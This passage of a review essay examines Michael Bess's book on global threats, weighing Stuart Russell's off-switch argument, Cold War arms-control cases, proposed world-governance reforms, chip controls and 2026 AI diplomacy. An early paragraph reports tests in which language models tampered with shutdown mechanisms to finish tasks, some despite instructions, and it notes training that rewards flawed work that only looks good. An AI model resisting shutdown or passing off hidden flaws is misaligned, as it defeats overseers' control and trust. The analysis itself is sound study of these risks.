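The off-switch game does not tell engineers how to build a machine that reasons this way, and developers make today's language models differently. They first train a large neural network to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. They then adjust it to favour answers that people, or other models standing in for people, rate highly, and solutions that pass automatic checks. Human judgement shapes the result, which partly matches Russell's idea of learning from behaviour, but developers don't give the model a list of possible human preferences with a probability for each. Many internal procedures could produce the same good answers in training, including some that involve no doubt about what people want.

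*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* similarly argues that this kind of training has no natural place for such uncertainty. Russell answered that future systems might combine trained networks with parts that people program directly, and in *If We Succeed* he expected the field to move that way within a decade. Four years later, the leading models still depend mainly on large trained networks. Ratings also have a weakness. Garber and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters could not see everything, so training could favour work that looked good but had hidden flaws.

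Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether such models accept correction. In ordinary use they usually stop or change course when someone tells them to. But in some contrived tests, models tampered with a mechanism about to shut them down, apparently to finish a task, and a few did so despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Clearer instructions reduced the tampering in some tests, so confusion about priorities probably explains part of it. That is only mildly reassuring, because in Russell's coffee argument a strong tendency to finish the job is enough to make a machine resist shutdown, even without a wish to survive. These tests support his diagnosis more than his remedy, since none of the models follows his design.

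### How much control the design would restore

Bess's claim that the design restores ultimate control is too strong. His emphasis on machines that are never 100 per cent certain also misses a condition in the theorem. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to wait only if it thinks the particular action might be harmful and trusts people to recognise the harm. A machine that can't tell whether an action is worth 10 or 15 may stay uncertain for ever and still have no reason to wait, because it should do the same thing in either case.

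People would have the last word only while the machine calculated that this was in their interest. That calculation depends on the beliefs its designers gave it at the start. Neth objects that getting these beliefs right may be as hard as writing down the correct objective, which the design was meant to make unnecessary. Russell compares his approach to writing a procedure for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. The comparison is fair about the work saved, but anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, and there is no equally simple check on a machine's account of what people want.

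Russell is more cautious than Bess's summary and lists several unsolved problems. People's actions are an imperfect guide to what they want, since a chess player who makes a losing move still wanted to win. A machine that serves many people has to weigh their preferences against one another, including those of people who wish others harm. Preferences also change, and a machine might gradually shape them into ones that are easier to satisfy. An off switch would be little protection against that, because the people holding it wouldn't want to use it.

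Russell's design also cannot restrain someone who decides not to use it. He is "less sanguine" about enforcing standards than about reaching agreement on them, and he compares the problem to malware, which governments and companies have never contained.

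## The book's historical cases and the measures it proposes

In *The International Dimension* (2022), Bess argues that governments fail to enforce standards like these, and sensible safeguards in general, because states compete in a self-help system with no authority above them. His main cases are the 1946 US plan for international control of atomic weapons, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and Ronald Reagan's 1983 missile shield. He thinks all three were steps in the right direction but fell far short, mainly because every nation was fending for itself.

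That explanation is hard to test, because modern states have always lived in a self-help system, both when they reached agreements that worked and when they failed to. The system can explain why cooperation is difficult in general, but explaining a particular failure requires examining that case more closely.

### The atomic plan of 1946

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could be used in making a bomb. The committee left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate to the United Nations, added "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.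 The United States would destroy its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains.

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the Soviet Union had no bomb yet and insisted on keeping its veto. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the weapons first. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan on the last day of 1946, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council stopped it. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

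Much of this fits Bess's explanation. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe two obstacles that rivals would have faced with any plan. One was the order of the steps, since Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the start, with nothing comparable from the Americans. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The other obstacle was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed more about Soviet defences than Stalin could safely reveal.

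But Zaidi and Dafoe also found causes that have less to do with the international system. Many American officials only half wanted the plan, because they thought the United States would keep its monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Baruch fought hard over the veto, although it hardly mattered, since a serious violation would have ended the agreement anyway and left the other countries free to go to war. He had also refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee's version. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and doubt that better policymaking would have prevented it, so their view is closer to Bess's than these blunders suggest.

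The encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan* notes that historians still disagree about whether the United States seriously expected the plan to pass. If it did not, the episode is weaker evidence of how a sincere offer would have fared.

### Germ weapons and the missile shield

The 1972 convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Member states later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose defence and commercial secrets.

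Rivalry explains the cheating, but cheating was also easy because the same equipment can make vaccines or anthrax, and an inspector has to work out which its owners intend. AI has this problem too, since a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help someone fix them or rob the bank. The convention had one advantage that an AI treaty would lack. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because germ weapons seemed to add little for a country with nuclear ones, whereas few governments think they can do without advanced AI.

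Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, nicknamed Star Wars, is the weakest of the three cases. Bess calls it a "brilliant technological fix" that went nowhere because Reagan did not embed it in a new international system. Many physicists thought it would not work. Hans Bethe, who had calculated that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, was a prominent critic. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society examined the lasers and particle beams that the more ambitious designs depended on. It found that their power and beam quality had to improve at least a hundredfold before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defence, and that researchers would need a decade or more to learn whether such weapons could be effective.

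The standard for success was also extremely high. The Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 long-range warheads, so a shield that stopped 99 per cent of them would have let 100 through. Three layers of defence that each stopped 90 per cent would have let through only ten if they failed independently, but a decoy that got past one layer might well have got past the next. The Soviet Union could also have built more missiles in response.

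A better version of Bess's point is that political change can make a technical problem much easier. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan offered to share the shield, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. If the two countries had trusted each other enough to cut their arsenals to 100 warheads each, the same 99 per cent shield would have let through about one. But most of the reduction in danger would have come from the cuts, and somebody would still have had to build a shield that stopped 99 per cent. Similarly, a treaty might give researchers more time to work on the problems in Russell's design, but they would still have to solve them.

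### Cases in which cooperation worked

Bess contrasts these cases with three more encouraging ones. Western European countries that had fought each other for centuries were in ruins in 1950, but they moved by "ten thousand small, incremental steps" to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which bound them into a partial union. Environmentalists have changed almost every part of the modern economy since the 1960s despite powerful opponents, though Bess grants that it is less green than they had hoped. The United States and the Soviet Union, while still enemies, allowed each other limited inspections of their military sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

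The INF Treaty is the most useful of these cases for thinking about AI. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it without a world government. The self-help system that helped defeat the 1946 plan was still in place, but unlike in 1946, both sides had plenty of other weapons to fall back on, satellites could monitor them, and inspectors were looking for large objects they could count. The treaty also proved fragile, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

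European integration is a less convincing model. It took 42 years even among democracies that mostly relied on American military protection and had little reason to start an arms race with one another, unlike the United States and China.

### The measures and their dates

Bess spreads his proposals over more than a century. The introduction and *Do It Now* present the near-term measures, and *Constructive Moves on the International Front for the Next 25 Years* covers the period to about 2047. *Taking the United Nations Up a Notch* (2022) and *Global Government in a World of Democracies and Dictatorships* (2022) describe the later stages.

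| Date | General reforms | Measures that bear on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Pacts on carbon emissions, pandemic preparation, a US biotechnology agency | Safety research, preparation for mass unemployment |
| Within 25 years | A larger Security Council, limits on the veto, more peacebuilding by the General Assembly | A treaty on AI and cyberwarfare |
| By 2100 | An elected World Parliament, a standing UN army | No separate measure in the summary |
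| By 2150 | A federal system with a constitution, a court and weighted voting | A UN Office for Emerging Technologies |

Weighted voting would replace the veto and give each country influence in proportion to its population and economic power. National governments would keep most of their present work. The federal level would handle truly global matters, including military security and dangerous technologies.

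Bess says more about unemployment in his chapter in Holm and Deese's *How Democracy Survives* (2023). He favours a guaranteed minimum income, a monthly payment to everyone in need that shrinks as other income rises. For example, if the guarantee were $1,500 and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the payment would stop at an income of $3,000 a month. He wants the payment to be a lifelong entitlement because he doubts that enough new jobs will appear.

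Bess's near-term measures include a federal Office for Emerging Biotechnology in the United States and similar offices in as many other countries as possible, but the chapter summaries mention no such office for AI. The introduction likewise recommends "government oversight for synthetic biology" but, for AI, only that governments promote safety research. This may be because he did not expect the most worrying machines before the 2050s. Now that capable agents have arrived, the omission looks like a mistake. The proposed AI treaty is also thin. Bess attaches inspections to a new pact on biological weapons, but the summary does not mention any for AI.

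In the 2023 chapter, Bess imagines a proper regulator in a fictional scene set in 2152. A UN AI Security Agency stops people from building superintelligent machines outside strict rules. It looks for suspicious hardware purchases, hidden payments and unexplained growth in network traffic, and offenders go to prison for life. To catch them, the agency depends on a network of powerful AI systems that the UN holds in trust for humankind. The same network proposes most of the world's laws, and people usually end up voting for them. The narrator admits that this sometimes feels like a dictatorship. In this story weighted voting arrives in 2060 and the World Parliament in 2080, decades earlier than in the book, so Bess evidently does not treat the dates as fixed. He calls the book's own timetable speculative.

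### Whether AI is easier to hide than a bomb

Whether any agency could do this job depends partly on how visible AI development is. Bess expects advanced AI to be easier to make and hide than nuclear weapons.

That is not yet true of the most capable models. Training one takes many thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies dominate their supply. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. The largest data centres use as much power as a city and are visible from space. Governments can exploit this. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas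 data centres. Laboratories can also get round controls, as Moonshot had done by renting chips abroad that it could not import.

A finished model is much easier to hide because it is a set of files, and anyone who has the files can copy them. Some developers publish their models, and nobody can take a model back once it is public. The best of these open models are only months behind the leading closed ones. Someone who steals a model needs only enough computers to run it, but building a bomb from a stolen design still requires uranium.

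Training is also becoming cheaper. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continued for three years, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need

10²⁶ / 6³ ≈ 5 × 10²³.

A treaty that capped the size of training runs would have to lower its cap just as fast to keep covering systems of the same ability. Bess's claim is therefore more accurate for imitators than for pioneers, and the best time to introduce controls is while only a few organisations can build the most capable systems, which is a reason to move faster than he proposes.

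Besides the difference in detection, Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies lead in AI and use it throughout the economy. They add that extra bombs are worth little to a country that can already retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which a better AI stops being worth having. States might therefore find it harder to agree on a limit on AI, even if they could verify one.

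### The realist objection

In *The Other Path to 2100* (2022), Bess writes that some prominent scholars of international relations expect China, the United States and Russia to go on competing for dominance, with India, Brazil, Japan and perhaps a more united Europe also competing. He agrees that the means of managing the four dangers would be "distressingly weak" in such a world.

Bess replies in the introduction that cooperation is not all or nothing, because its benefits grow "in direct proportion" to the solutions that countries put into practice. Even small agreements help immediately and make later ones easier.

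Bess's reply is nearly right for climate change, since a tonne of carbon that one country does not emit helps whatever the others do. For AI, it depends on how much risk each developer poses. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If five of them adopt perfect safeguards, it falls to about 10 per cent, so cooperation by half the companies removes nearly half the danger. But if each company has a 50 per cent chance, the same safeguards lower the total only from 99.9 to 97 per cent. Partial cooperation also achieves less if the other five speed up to take advantage. Bess's reply is therefore good when each developer poses a small danger, but poor for machines that nobody knows how to control.

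In *Conclusion* (2022), Bess also relies on growing economic interdependence to make cooperation more attractive. The chip trade is a counterexample, because the United States has used China's dependence on foreign chips to pressure it.

Bess admits that a world government could also go wrong. In *What Could Go Wrong?* (2022), he considers a deadlocked global legislature, and a country or group of countries that seizes control and creates a superstate or provokes a civil war. Powerful AI would make such a seizure worse, because whoever took over the government in his 2152 story would also control the machines.

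### The timetable and the diplomacy of 2026

Governments have started talking about AI sooner than Bess's schedule required. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

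The other efforts are broader but no more binding. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

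Bess could fairly count these steps as the kind of small beginning he has in mind, though none of them is the treaty he wanted by about 2047. An incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before their first treaties limiting nuclear arms. The realists can also point to a new US rule, from the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, that restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Guterres's deadline is far more ambitious than anything in the book's near-term programme, which suggests that the UN's secretary-general does not think the organisation can wait for the reforms Bess has planned for it.

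### How reviewers received the book

Independent reviews are scarce. Michael Ray Taylor, in Chapter 16, called the book an "engrossing — if often horrifying — read" and thought it showed ways for humanity to escape destruction. He liked that it paired frightening scenes with proposed remedies, and noted that worldwide cooperation seems unlikely in an age of authoritarian strongmen. He did not examine the book's technical argument about AI.

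The other praise comes from several endorsements that Cambridge, the publisher, lists under "Reviews" on its page for Bess's book. The environmental historian Donald Worster calls the book "sane, balanced, and deeply informed", and Michael Vandenbergh, a colleague of Bess's at Vanderbilt, finds its solutions "insightful" and "viable". NetGalley, a site that distributes advance copies, labels comments by both men on the book as "Advance Praise", so they are not independent verdicts. Thomas Weiss, a scholar of the United Nations at the City University of New York, is more guarded. He hopes that Bess is right and writes that the term "existential threat" undoubtedly describes two of the four dangers, climate change and pandemics, but he does not say whether it describes AI.
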